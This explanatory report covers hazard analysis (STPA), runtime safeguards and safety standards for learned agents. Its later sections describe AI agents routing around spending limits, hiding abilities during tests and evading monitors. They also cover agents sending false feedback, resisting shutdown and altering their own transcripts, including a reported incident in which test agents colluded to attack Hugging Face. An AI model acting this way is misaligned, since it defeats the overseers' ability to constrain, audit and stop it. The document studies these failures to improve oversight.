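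The missing constraint is that no more than two robots may be in the corridor at once. A motion controller can't enforce this because it receives no data on how many other robots are there. The dispatcher has that information, but it is a trained model, so nobody can guarantee that it will follow the rule. The control structure therefore needs a separate component, between the dispatcher and the motion controllers, to enforce the constraint.

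That box could be a conventional traffic controller, which receives every robot's position and has two permits for the corridor. A robot without a permit must stop before the entrance. A robot returns its permit when it leaves, but the traffic controller reissues the permit only after a position report confirms that the robot has gone. If a robot breaks down or loses contact inside, its permit remains in use. If the traffic controller fails, no more robots can enter.

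This works like the lock that lets one robot at a time into a junction, except that it lets in two. It doesn't account for a pallet that staff leave in the corridor, and the number of permits would have to change if someone installed a new rack there.

### Amazon's analysis of a mobile robot

Adding robots can also slow the safeguards. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) presents an STPA by Amazon Robotics of a robot much like those in the running example. The robot carries goods among people at up to 2 m/s, and a neural network combines its laser scans and camera images.

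In one scenario, 50 robots operate in a system designed for 20. No component has failed, but the delay before a robot responds rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds, so a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 36 centimetres before it reacts, instead of about 4. The robot's operating domain allows up to 40 robots in a zone, which rules out 50 but still permits twice the number the system was designed for. In another scenario, 15 people and eight other robots are nearby. Every component works within its specification, but the total delay is 116 milliseconds, above Negri's target of 100.

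The analysis also found that the robot's safety logic had only two responses, normal running and an emergency stop. Negri requires a robot to move no faster than 1 m/s within two metres of a person and 0.5 m/s within one metre, but the original design had no way to impose these limits. A robot could pass a worker too fast because it was not close enough to trigger an emergency stop. It could also mistake a harmless object for a hazard, stop, and block the way.

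Negri proposes a supervisor that predicts risks and can slow the robot before an emergency stop becomes necessary. If the sensor data are unfamiliar or getting worse, the supervisor has two seconds to order a speed of 0.5 m/s or less. A robot moving at 2 m/s could travel four metres in that time, so it would still need a faster protective stop if a person were directly ahead.

Negri says the new design satisfies all eight of its safety requirements, but this is a claim about the design, not a test result. In March 2026, simulation was under way and Amazon had not yet scheduled a pilot with ten robots. One target is to detect at least 98% of hazards in 50,000 test scenarios. A robot could meet this target and still miss one hazard in 50, so protecting people also requires a separate safeguard.

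### Do agents come to depend on their safeguards?

Developers often train an agent with its safeguard switched on, so that it can explore without causing damage. The agent may then learn to rely on the safeguard rather than to act safely.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents in simulation to test this. They ran each agent 100 times with and without the safeguard. The agents in the table had to dock a spacecraft, and a Simplex switch guarded them during training. Some lost a little reward each time the switch intervened.

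| Docking task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with safeguard | Success without safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

On the two-dimensional task, the agents clearly depended on the safeguard. The penalty reduced this dependence but did not eliminate it. Results varied between agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training, so a company can't infer from one training run that the next version will not depend on the safeguard.

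As in the drone study, the success rate can also hide dangerous behaviour. With another version of the switch, agents trained without a penalty succeeded 85% of the time with the safeguard and 83% without it, so they seemed not to depend on it. But without the safeguard, they broke a speed limit on about two-thirds of their steps, compared with about one step in 560 for agents trained with the penalty. Agents trained with neither a safeguard nor a penalty also broke the limits on about half their steps, so the lack of a penalty explains more of the violations than training with the safeguard does.

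An agent's dependence on a safeguard may not matter if the safeguard is always on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) recommends training and deploying an agent with the same filter. It gives a proof that, with enough training, such an agent performs as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the agent is exposed to a filter's corrections during training and learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

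Two other studies suggest that leaving the safeguard out of training also has drawbacks. In *FAITH* (2026), agents that did not train through the filter performed worse because they never adapted to it, and safety also declined slightly. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing both the safeguard and its penalty roughly doubled a measure of how far the system strayed on one task and tripled it on another. Because the study removed both together, the separate effect of each is unknown.

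*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method aimed at agents that can eventually work without a filter. The method filters unsafe actions during training and also rewards the agent for choosing actions that need no correction. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. Removing the filter is useful where it would need too much computing power, but it leaves the robot with no separate safeguard in situations its training did not cover.

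Even if a safeguard is permanent, an agent that depends on it will need it more often. The warehouse's target of one dangerous failure in a million hours was based on the dispatcher needing the protective stop only once in 100 hours. If it needed the stop once a minute, a stop that fails once in 10,000 uses would fail about once a week. The developers should therefore penalise interventions during training, count them during tests, and also run the agent in simulation with the safeguard off. The Have Leash plan includes flights with networks trained both with and without the filter, which would extend this comparison to real aircraft.

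### What monitoring in operation adds

Once the system is in service, the number of protective stops can serve as a safety performance indicator. At one stop per 100 hours, the warehouse's 14,400 robot-hours a month should produce about 144 stops. If the stops are independent, chance would rarely push the monthly count above 170, so 200 stops in a month would be a clear warning. At one injury per million hours, the owners would expect only one injury in about six years.

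In a 2025 lecture, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich recommends tracking anomalies and near misses because they can reveal new kinds of failure before harm occurs. For known hazards, engineers can define a margin around each dangerous state and record every time the system enters that margin.

Some near misses leave no trace in such a record. In Dietterich's example, a car has to stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian jumps out of its way, so the car measures a gap of more than two metres and records no violation. To detect the near miss, the software would have to estimate where the pedestrian would have been without jumping. Dietterich proposes this as a research topic, so engineers can't yet assume that a monitor will do it reliably. In the warehouse, staff could report such cases.

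Monitoring should also detect when the system leaves its operating domain. Some of these checks are simple, such as counting the robots in a zone, measuring delays or confirming that the floor plan is current. Recognising an unfamiliar object is harder. Dietterich describes an experiment in which researchers trained an image network on six kinds of object and then showed it four new kinds. For many of the new images, the network's internal activity was too similar to its activity for familiar objects to tell them apart. Training on a wider range of images may help, but no method is guaranteed to detect everything new.

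Gradual changes can escape notice for a different reason. In one of Negri's scenarios, new lighting reduces the accuracy of a robot's perception from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. Negri requires an investigation when a safety indicator falls by more than 5%. If the decline were steady and the rule meant five percentage points, the alert would come after about ten weeks, by which time the error rate would have risen from 1.8% to 6.8%. An alert based on the error rate could come much sooner. Both alerts depend on someone checking a sample of the robot's decisions, because the robot can't measure its own accuracy without knowing the right answers.

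### When to redo the analysis

Dietterich argues that design is never finished and that engineers should keep the design process ready to resume. For hazard analysis, this means keeping a record of the assumptions behind each result, so that a change leads to a review of the parts it affects:

| What happens | What needs to be redone |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain the dispatcher, but its commands and the lower layers stay the same | Tests of the dispatcher, including how often it needs the safeguards |
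| The dispatcher gains a new command or access to a setting | The control structure and the search for unsafe control actions |
| Engineers change a scanner, brake or filter | The safe limits, the related loss scenarios, and tests of the agent with the new equipment |
| The owners add robots or change the layout | The analysis of delays, combined commands and fleet-level limits |
| Conditions leave the operating domain | All assumptions that no longer hold, with operations restricted in the meantime |
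| A near miss occurs that no loss scenario explains | The loss scenarios, and the list of hazards if the event reveals a new one |

The owners need to keep enough staff to review near misses. Dietterich counts budget cuts and staff reductions among the disturbances a safety system must withstand, because organisations tend to drift toward the limits of safe operation. After a year without injuries, the reviewers may look like an unnecessary expense.

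## Does the method hold for general-purpose agents that may act against the limits?

The learned agents described so far do nothing worse than make mistakes. Hazard analysis usually assumes that any controller fails this way, because it has false information or follows a poor rule, and the analyst works out how this happens. A general-purpose agent built on a language model can also plan many steps ahead and try another route when a safeguard blocks the first. It doesn't have to be hostile to do this, because it may only be trying to finish its task.

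Suppose the warehouse's office agent has reached its daily limit of $500 in refunds when another customer complains about a broken item. An agent that has lost count might call the refund tool again, and the tool would reject the call. An agent that looks for a solution might instead email the accounts department and ask someone to pay the customer by hand. It has permission to send emails, so no tool would stop it, and the company would lose more than $500 that day.

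### What changes when an agent searches for a way around

The control structure may be incomplete. In the office example, the analyst drew an arrow from the email tool to the customers, but none from the agent through the accounts department to the company's bank account. If the analyst assumes that the agent may give any command, the analysis covers hostile agents as well as mistaken ones. But it covers only the commands in the diagram, because the analyst can't write a constraint for a command that nobody knew the agent could give.

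Failure rates also mean less. Suppose a checkpoint misses one in 1,000 harmful sequences of calls. If the agent makes one harmful mistake a month at random, it will take about 83 years on average for one to get through. But if the agent tries different sequences one after another, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. An agent that learns from each refusal would probably need fewer.

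If the agent can influence both safeguards, adding the second helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. In the office, a manager who approves payments would be a second safeguard, but the manager would read the agent's own explanation of why the payment is needed. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues describe the same problem in code review in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). A reviewer who receives an agent's code together with its explanation tends to confirm the stated intent instead of judging the code independently. They argue that this affects even careful reviewers.

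Tests are good evidence only if the agent behaves in service as it did under test. If the office agent can recognise invented customers, 3,000 perfect tests show only how it treats them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which tests could mislead developers. An agent might behave well during evaluation and pursue other goals once detection is unlikely. Or it might hide some of its abilities, so that its developers give it safeguards designed for a weaker system. In both cases the developers have a false process model of the agent, and the feedback that should correct that model comes from the agent itself.

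### How STPA describes a loss of control

Researchers use "loss of control" for anything from a brief deviation to a permanent end of human oversight. Carlucci and colleagues use a practical definition for AI companies that deploy agents internally, in which control is lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

In such a company's control structure, the agent controls software tools, as the dispatcher controls robots, and people control the agent. They can change its instructions, restrict its permissions or shut it down, and they receive feedback through logs and monitoring.

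Barrett and colleagues list what could go wrong at each point in this loop. The people in charge may react too slowly because the agent works much faster than they do, or they may be unwilling to shut it down because the business depends on it. They may have tested for one goal when training produced another that looks the same in tests. The agent may carry out only the commands that suit its own goals, or reject a genuine command by treating the sender as an imposter.

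This is a reasonable extension of STPA, because an analyst can record that people have a false process model without first deciding whether the agent deceived them or they misread its results. STPA already covers people, who can also deceive their managers and get around rules. Barrett and colleagues point out that a chief executive controls an organisation whose combined abilities far exceed the executive's own. They accept that AI deception could differ from human deception in speed and scale, and that controlling a superintelligent AI is a different problem from controlling a company.

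They suggest that if no control structure could keep some future system within its limits, the analysis could at least show the system's designers that they shouldn't build it. But the analyst would have to notice that the structure fails, which is difficult if the agent can find ways around it that the analyst can't.

Barrett and colleagues tried their list of prompts on an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and many of the prompts applied. This shows the list is usable, but the same team wrote both the list and the case, and did not compare STPA with other methods.

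In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) makes a broader argument from the 2018 and 2019 crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Faulty sensors and badly designed automation contributed to both crashes, but the US House of Representatives also found financial pressure, false assumptions about pilot performance, concealment, conflicts of interest and too much influence by Boeing over its own oversight. Dobbe concludes that a well-performing AI model is neither sufficient nor always necessary for safety, and that developers should assume the system will fail and show how they would then prevent harm.

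Dobbe's advice also applies to agents that act against their limits, since people still have to decide whether to stop them. But preparing for an agent to fail is easier than preparing for it to search for ways around its limits. A company can rehearse its response to a wrong refund without considering that the agent might email the accounts department to get around a limit.

### A constraint on matching safeguards to capabilities

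Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a typical AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. They reconstructed the company from public documents, so their findings don't describe any particular developer. The controllers in their control structure are an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent, which writes code and runs commands that change the company's codebase.

One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. They derive three constraints from it:

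1. The safeguards must match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times.
2. If the model exceeds them, the system must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do.
3. If this has already led to losses, the system must halt the model, audit everything it did and repair the harm. The model may not resume until the company has validated the safeguards against the capabilities it has shown.

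The third constraint is especially useful because it requires a plan for what happens after prevention fails. The first is much harder to enforce than a speed limit, because no instrument measures capability directly and a model may hide some of it in tests. The second is also hard to enforce, because the monitoring that should detect a mismatch is itself one of the safeguards, and a model too capable for the safeguards may also be able to evade the monitoring.

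Engineers could enforce a narrower version. Carlucci and colleagues observe that a company calibrates its monitoring to its current model, so replacing the model can immediately create a gap in the monitoring. A program can't measure the new model's capability, but it could check the version number and withhold permissions from any new version until staff have recalibrated the monitoring. This would stop a new model from automatically inheriting the old one's permissions, though it would not reveal hidden abilities.

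The study also considers what happens if the oversight team stops an agent too late, for example because the team is waiting for approval or the warning is stuck in a queue. According to public descriptions, human review happens about 30 minutes after an agent finishes a session, but some sessions last hours or days. If a session lasts ten hours and monitoring starts only at the end, a harmful action in the first minute could go unreviewed for about ten and a half hours, and the harm could spread during that time even if the monitoring system works as designed.

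### Objections and replies

One objection is the amount of work the analysis takes. Carlucci and colleagues identified 22 unsafe control actions and about 250 loss scenarios for only three controllers, and a real company would have a much larger control structure. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that a team can concentrate on the losses that matter most and reuse parts of the analysis for other products. The team still needs a detailed control structure, but it can leave out unsafe control actions that don't lead to those losses.

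Language models can do some of the remaining work. Carlucci and colleagues had one instance of a model draft the scenarios and another group them into 35 general types. They warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider. If the model that drafts the scenarios is also the one under analysis, it influences the criteria for its own evaluation, which is another of the study's hazards. The objection about labour is therefore the easiest to answer, but a company shouldn't reduce the labour by letting an agent analyse itself.

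A more serious objection is that the results depend on the analyst's imagination. STPA prompts the analyst to ask how each command could be unsafe, but someone must first include that command in the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards, but reply that the method lets others audit these judgements. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* similarly emphasises traceability. It links each scenario to a hazard and a loss, so reviewers can check an existing safety case against the list and update the analysis when the system changes. The paper doesn't claim that only STPA could find these causes.

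This reply is convincing when the alternative is an unstructured workshop, which may leave no record of what people considered. It is less convincing for an agent that searches for omissions, because reviewers can trace only the scenarios on the list. Barrett and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique can guarantee a complete list.

Critics can also object that STPA gives no probabilities, so it can't show which of the 35 types of scenario a company should address first. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately don't rank them. They think the necessary numbers don't exist, because there is no agreed way to divide a loss of control into steps, no past catastrophe to estimate a rate from, and no mature test of how inclined a model is to misbehave. This is a good reason not to invent figures. A low rate would also offer limited reassurance about an agent that searches,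 as the checkpoint calculation shows. But the company must still use judgement to decide where to spend its money.

There is also no proof that STPA prevents accidents with general-purpose agents. The comparisons described earlier mostly count the causes or requirements that analysts find, rather than the accidents prevented. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice, since that would require a developer's operational data. They add that there is no established risk management standard for general-purpose AI to compare their methods with. A company should therefore use STPA to find problems and test separately whether its solutions work.

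The last objection is that an agent acting against its limits is a security problem. Safety engineers mostly look for what could go wrong, while security engineers look for what an opponent could reach. Barrett and colleagues reply that STPA can start from any loss, including a security breach. A security version, STPA-Sec, keeps STPA's four steps and adds scenarios in which someone deliberately interferes with commands or feedback. DO-356A, an aviation security standard, refers to STPA.

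Several of Carlucci and colleagues' scenarios already involve such behaviour. An agent may send false feedback, act quickly when it detects that someone is shutting it down, or leave other programs running after it stops. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that FRAM, another method in their study, is more limited. It examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't fit an agent that adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring.

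STPA can therefore describe an opponent, but analysts using it may not search for routes of attack as persistently as an opponent would. An outside attacker first has to break in, whereas an agent starts with all the permissions its work requires. Security teams often pay people to attack a system and report the routes they find. Analysts could use those reports to add links they had left out, then use STPA to identify which losses each link might cause.

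### What was missing before the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another during a test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents communicated through a shared service for installing software, which, as far as METR understands, was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate.

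The missing link ran from one agent to another through the shared service, since one agent's requests could become the other's information. A control structure without that link would be incomplete, even if it correctly showed each agent sending requests to the service and receiving software from it.

The sharing matters because it lets each agent use gaps that the others find. Suppose each of 1,200 agents tries three different harmful sequences against the checkpoint that misses one in 1,000. An isolated agent has about a 0.3% chance of finding a gap. If the agents share their results, there is a 97% chance that at least one finds a gap that all of them can then use. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, which tests of single agents would not have revealed.

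The assessment here of whether STPA would have listed the link is the author's own, not a finding by METR or OpenAI. It uses Carlucci and colleagues' June 2026 study as an example of what analysts were producing just before the incident. The comparison is imperfect because the study covered a coding agent at work, not a test of hacking ability.

| Part of the incident | Where it appears in the June study |
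|---|---|
| Agents communicated through a shared service | The background document names communication between agents as a known risk, but the control structure has only one agent |
| Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat | One scenario has an agent working around a restriction, but the study links it only to needless permission changes and to commands that the agent fails to run |
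| Agents altered parts of their own records | A scenario covers false feedback |
| Staff received a warning but let the test continue | An unsafe control action covers an oversight team that does not stop a harmful agent |

The June analysis would therefore have missed the link, even though its background document mentioned the risk. Barrett and colleagues would have missed it too, because they left interactions between agents out of their scope. STPA allows for such interactions, since its general list of causes includes inputs from other controllers. It doesn't require the analyst to draw the second agent, but an analyst who drew both agents and the shared service could have asked what else could change what each agent read, and would probably have found the link.

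Writing the isolation down as a safety constraint, such as "Agents under test must not exchange information", would have helped because it would have led analysts to ask what enforces it. They have no reason to ask as long as isolation remains an assumption about the test.

The link was also known before the attack. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI knew in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The main message board that METR investigated began 11 days later. A company that updated its control structure after every near miss would have had time to add the link.

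STPA would almost certainly have listed the failure to stop the test, which is a withheld command. It is harder to explain why staff might withhold it. Carlucci and colleagues' scenarios include people who have seen so many harmless warnings that they need a stronger one before they act, and people who expect that stopping the work would harm them or their organisation. They also found that AI companies' public documents describe a power to pause or restrict a model without naming who holds it. These points do not establish why OpenAI's staff decided as they did, but a company could check each of them before its next test.

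Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also reports that an internal tool raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, and that OpenAI found evidence the next day that its agents were involved.

OpenAI's plan to prevent another such incident covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. CyberScoop reports that the company will restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects and alert staff within 30 minutes. In STPA terms, isolation removes the unwanted link and faster alerts improve the feedback. An alert within 30 minutes could be soon enough in a similar case, since the attack began almost three days after the first message on the main board. But staff had an alert on 27 June and let the test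 continue, so they also need a rule for when to stop a test.

Monitoring is also weaker if the agents can change its records. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A safeguard that relies on an agent's own transcript is not fully independent of the agent, so the company also needs records that the agent cannot edit.

METR's findings also have limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the week of 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of the June decision relies on what the company said.

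Hindsight also makes the missing link look more obvious than it was. A fairer trial would measure how many analysts draw an arrow between the agents when they are given a description of the test as it stood in early June but not told what happened.

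## What do safety standards and regulators accept?

Most standards and regulators will accept a learned agent if a conventional safeguard keeps it safe. Fewer will accept a learned component as the safeguard that protects people, and those ask for more evidence. The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding law, while standards from ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), IEC and ASTM are voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator requires them. Several relevant documents are still drafts or proposals.

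### Why requirements are hard to trace into a network

Engineers who write safety-related software usually have to show where each requirement is implemented and tested. Suppose a robot may not exceed 0.5 metres a second within one metre of a person. In a hand-written motion controller, an assessor can trace that requirement to a part of the design, then to a few lines of code, then to the tests of those lines. The assessor can also work back from a line of code to the requirement it serves.

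The main international document on applying functional safety engineering to AI is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reprints it unchanged. According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it.

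TR 5469 gives several reasons why the usual methods suit learned components poorly. The training examples serve as the specification, so an assessor has no separate statements to trace. Safety measures are also no longer independent of each other. A programmer can add a rule for kneeling people and test it alone, but adding pictures of kneeling people to the training data may weaken an earlier measure.

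Test coverage is also much less informative for neural networks. In ordinary software, the structure of the code roughly matches that of the problem, so a line that no test has run often means a situation that nobody has tried. A simple network does the same arithmetic for every input, so one test can run every line of its code and leave almost every situation untested.

### Assuring the learned component itself

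One way to respond is to collect enough evidence about the learned component to trust it with a safety function. TR 5469 suggests checking the test data against the hazard analysis by asking four questions:

1. Do the data include every safety-relevant scenario that the analysis found?
2. For each risk, do they cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it?
3. Are there enough examples of each situation, and are they diverse enough?
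4. Does the component give stable answers to inputs that a person would put in the same group?

For a network that detects people in the warehouse, the second question would lead testers to look for pictures of people kneeling, carrying boxes or standing half hidden behind racking. This partly restores the link between hazards and evidence, but only for hazards that the analysts found.

The best image classifier that the National Academies cite is wrong 3% of the time on a standard benchmark, while a common baseline for safety-critical systems is one error in a billion, a rate 30 million times lower. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark counts errors per image while safety targets usually count failures per hour, and a robot takes many images of the same person. Even so, their committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods can't close the gap alone.

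Training tends to trade accuracy in rare cases for accuracy in common ones. If one picture in 10,000 shows someone kneeling behind a fallen box, a network that misses every such person can still score 99.99%. The National Academies therefore recommend dividing the operating domain into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors do more harm. A separate verification team should write its own data requirements and collect its own data.

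The committee's findings also identify gaps that a careful company can't yet fill by itself:

- **Data requirements.** Engineers need better tools for specifying how much training data a component needs and how varied they must be.
- **Uncertainty.** A component should report how sure it is, and be right 99% of the time when it reports 99%. The system could then slow down when the component is unsure.
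- **Limits of the operating domain.** The detector that should notice when a system has left its domain often relies on learned perception, so it makes errors of its own.
- **Novelty.** Engineers can test a novelty detector only on novelties they have thought of. Before deployment, they can't check whether those resemble the ones to come.

The last gap is the most serious for anyone basing a safety claim on the component, because more testing of the same kind doesn't close it. The committee calls for new standards, regulations and test methods. Its report describes practice at the end of 2024, so some of the tools may have improved since. Ladkin, a safety engineer who commented on TR 5469 in the same year, similarly calls it an open question how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical applications (*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, 2024).

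### Relying on the layers around it

The alternative is to base the safety claim on conventional layers. TR 5469 recommends a robust architecture over improving the AI alone, and describes backup functions, limits on the AI's output, and barrier functions like those in the warehouse robots' filter. It also warns that limits can be too simple. If they are very tight, the component behaves like the limiter and training it adds little.

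The report allows a monitor to use AI as well, but the monitor's designers then have to justify how independent it is of the component it monitors. Using different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware for the two can reduce the chance that they make the same mistake. None of these proves independence, because two teams with different data may both have left out people on ladders.

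How much evidence a component needs depends on its role. TR 5469 offers an example of a scale of usage levels, which would apply to the warehouse roughly as follows:

| Level | Role of the AI | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within a safety function | A network decides when the protective stop should brake |
| A2 | Supports a safety function without making its decisions | A network reports that a scanner lens is probably dirty |
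| B | Helps engineers develop a safety function | A network suggests the shape of the scanner zones |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The dispatcher's speeds determine how often the protective stop has to act |
| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it | A network on a separate computer forecasts next week's orders |

The dispatcher is at level C even though it performs no safety function, because the report's example of that level is a change in the demand on a safety system. If the dispatcher could resize the scanner zones, it would probably move to A1.

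A second scale sorts the technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards, Class II needs additional methods, and Class III has no known suitable methods. One network can contain technology from more than one class. Its software libraries may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

According to the report, there is no known adequate approach for Class III technology at levels A to C, so a dispatcher that nobody can analyse would be a problem even behind a good protective stop. Only level D allows technology of any class. The owners could try to move the dispatcher toward D by limiting the demand it can place on the protective stop. For example, a robot that makes three protective stops in an hour could stay parked until a person has checked it. The owners could then design the stop for the highest demand that this rule permits, whatever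 the dispatcher does. An assessor might still disagree that this amounts to "no impact".

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will contain examples, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Companies can use the drafts to prepare, but can't yet claim compliance with a finished specification.

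People in the field are also cautious for practical reasons. Kindermann (2025) heads functional safety at a sensor manufacturer. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a mailing-list post about the drafting work, he expects that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk. He adds that engineers may one day have to explain why they did not use it.

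### The argument under MIL-HDBK-516C

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) gives a worked example of the second approach. It applies MIL-HDBK-516C, a US military handbook that lists airworthiness criteria and ways to verify each one, to a generic design in which a barrier filter checks a neural network's commands.

The handbook implicitly assumes that engineers can verify a controller directly. Its argument is that the aircraft is safe if the controller and the aircraft each have certain properties. With a filter, the argument needs three sets of properties, one each for the network, the filter and the aircraft, but the sets for the network and the aircraft are simpler. The handbook was not written with this kind of filter in mind, so the researchers had to write an assurance argument for why the three sets together make the aircraft safe. An assurance argument is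 a tree that starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

They examined the criteria relevant to autonomous control in section 14, on system safety, and section 15, on computer systems and software. Where the handbook's own verification method was practical, they kept it. They found two criteria that a complex network could not easily meet in that way:

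| Criterion | What it requires | What the filter contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3.3 | An evaluation of the software to eliminate hazardous events | It prevents the hazards covered by its safety constraints | Every hazard outside those constraints |
| 15.2.3 | A plan for verifying all functions of the integrated system | It shows that the control function keeps within its constraints | Nothing, according to the study |

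The filter therefore covers part of one criterion and, if the argument is right, the difficult part of another. The remaining criteria still apply to the system as usual. Under 14.3.3, any hazard for which nobody has written a constraint also remains with the network. If the filter enforces only separation and a geofence, it cannot be used to argue that manoeuvres will not injure the pilot.

The entry for 15.2.3 looks too generous. The criterion covers all functions, and the study treats keeping within the safety constraints as a main requirement of the control function. But a network may also have other tasks, such as flying in formation, and a filter that keeps the aircraft apart doesn't show that the network can do them.

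The argument relies on the property of barrier filters explained earlier, that a system starting inside the safe set stays there. This holds only if every command passes through the filter, its barrier functions are correct, and the filter can satisfy all of them at once.

Rowanhill and colleagues count 51 pieces of evidence that a developer would have to supply, although their list by type adds up to 55. The largest group is proofs and mathematical analysis. Others include simulations, expert reviews, computing needs and an STPA of the safety requirements. The evidence that the model of the aircraft is good enough is especially important, because an incomplete model let the delivery robot stray from its path.

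The study specifies this evidence but doesn't collect it for a particular aircraft, so it shows how a developer could argue for certification, not that an aircraft has passed. Several parts are also missing:

- For lack of time, the researchers did not analyse other important sections, including sections 4 and 6, which concern systems and control behaviour.
- The claim assumes that the aircraft carries out each command correctly.
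- It applies only while the network and filter have uninterrupted control, so it doesn't cover a handover to a pilot.
- The published argument omits the part on equipment faults, because the handbook's standard methods apply to them.

The study also includes a disclaimer that its views are not the official position of the US Air Force or government. It is best read as a proposal to certifiers, who would have to judge whether its argument is strong enough.

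### Cars and aircraft

In December 2024, ISO published the first edition of PAS 8800, a voluntary specification on safety and AI in road vehicles (ISO, 2024). It places AI within existing vehicle safety engineering and explains how ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, applies to developing AI systems. Its approach is mostly to assure the AI component. ISO may soon restructure the specification, since its list of new projects includes proposals for two separate parts, one for definitions and concepts and one for general requirements (ISO, 2026).

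ASTM F3269 is a voluntary standard for run time assurance of aircraft systems. Its 2021 edition covers systems with functions too complex for conventional certification. Developers have to assure a monitor, a switch and a recovery function, which limit what the complex function can do. The standard therefore suits a company that can explain how its backup controller works even though it can't explain its network.

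The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also developing ways to assure the network. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more advanced automation. It deals with models that developers freeze before approval and leaves reinforcement learning for later, so it would not cover a network like the one in Have Leash. For the systems it does cover, applicants have to consider an additional layer of protection where evidence about the model is insufficient. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications.

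The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance does not set certification rules. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. It proposes introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses.

### Binding law for machinery

The EU Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It allows machine learning in safety functions. But if a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, the manufacturer can't certify it alone, and an independent organisation called a notified body must take part in the assessment. The same applies to such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine.

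In the warehouse, this rule would not cover the protective stop as described, because the stop uses a scanner and a conventional circuit. It could cover a replacement that used a neural network to recognise people. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is arguable whether the rule covers a network that stays fixed after training. A cautious manufacturer would ask a notified body before designing the product.

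The control system of such a machine must also not make it act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A dispatcher that could shrink scanner zones until a robot no longer stopped in time would break this rule.

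### How the requirements compare

| Document | Status | May a learned component perform a safety function? | What must the safeguard be independent of? | What happens after retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding law | Yes, with outside assessment if it is self-evolving | No general rule for a separate safeguard, but learning may not change safety settings dangerously | Changes that may affect an approved type's conformity need further approval |
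| TR 5469 | Published information | Yes, for Class I and, with extra methods, Class II | The AI it monitors, especially if the monitor also uses AI | Developers plan and assess updates, and learning during operation is limited to level D |
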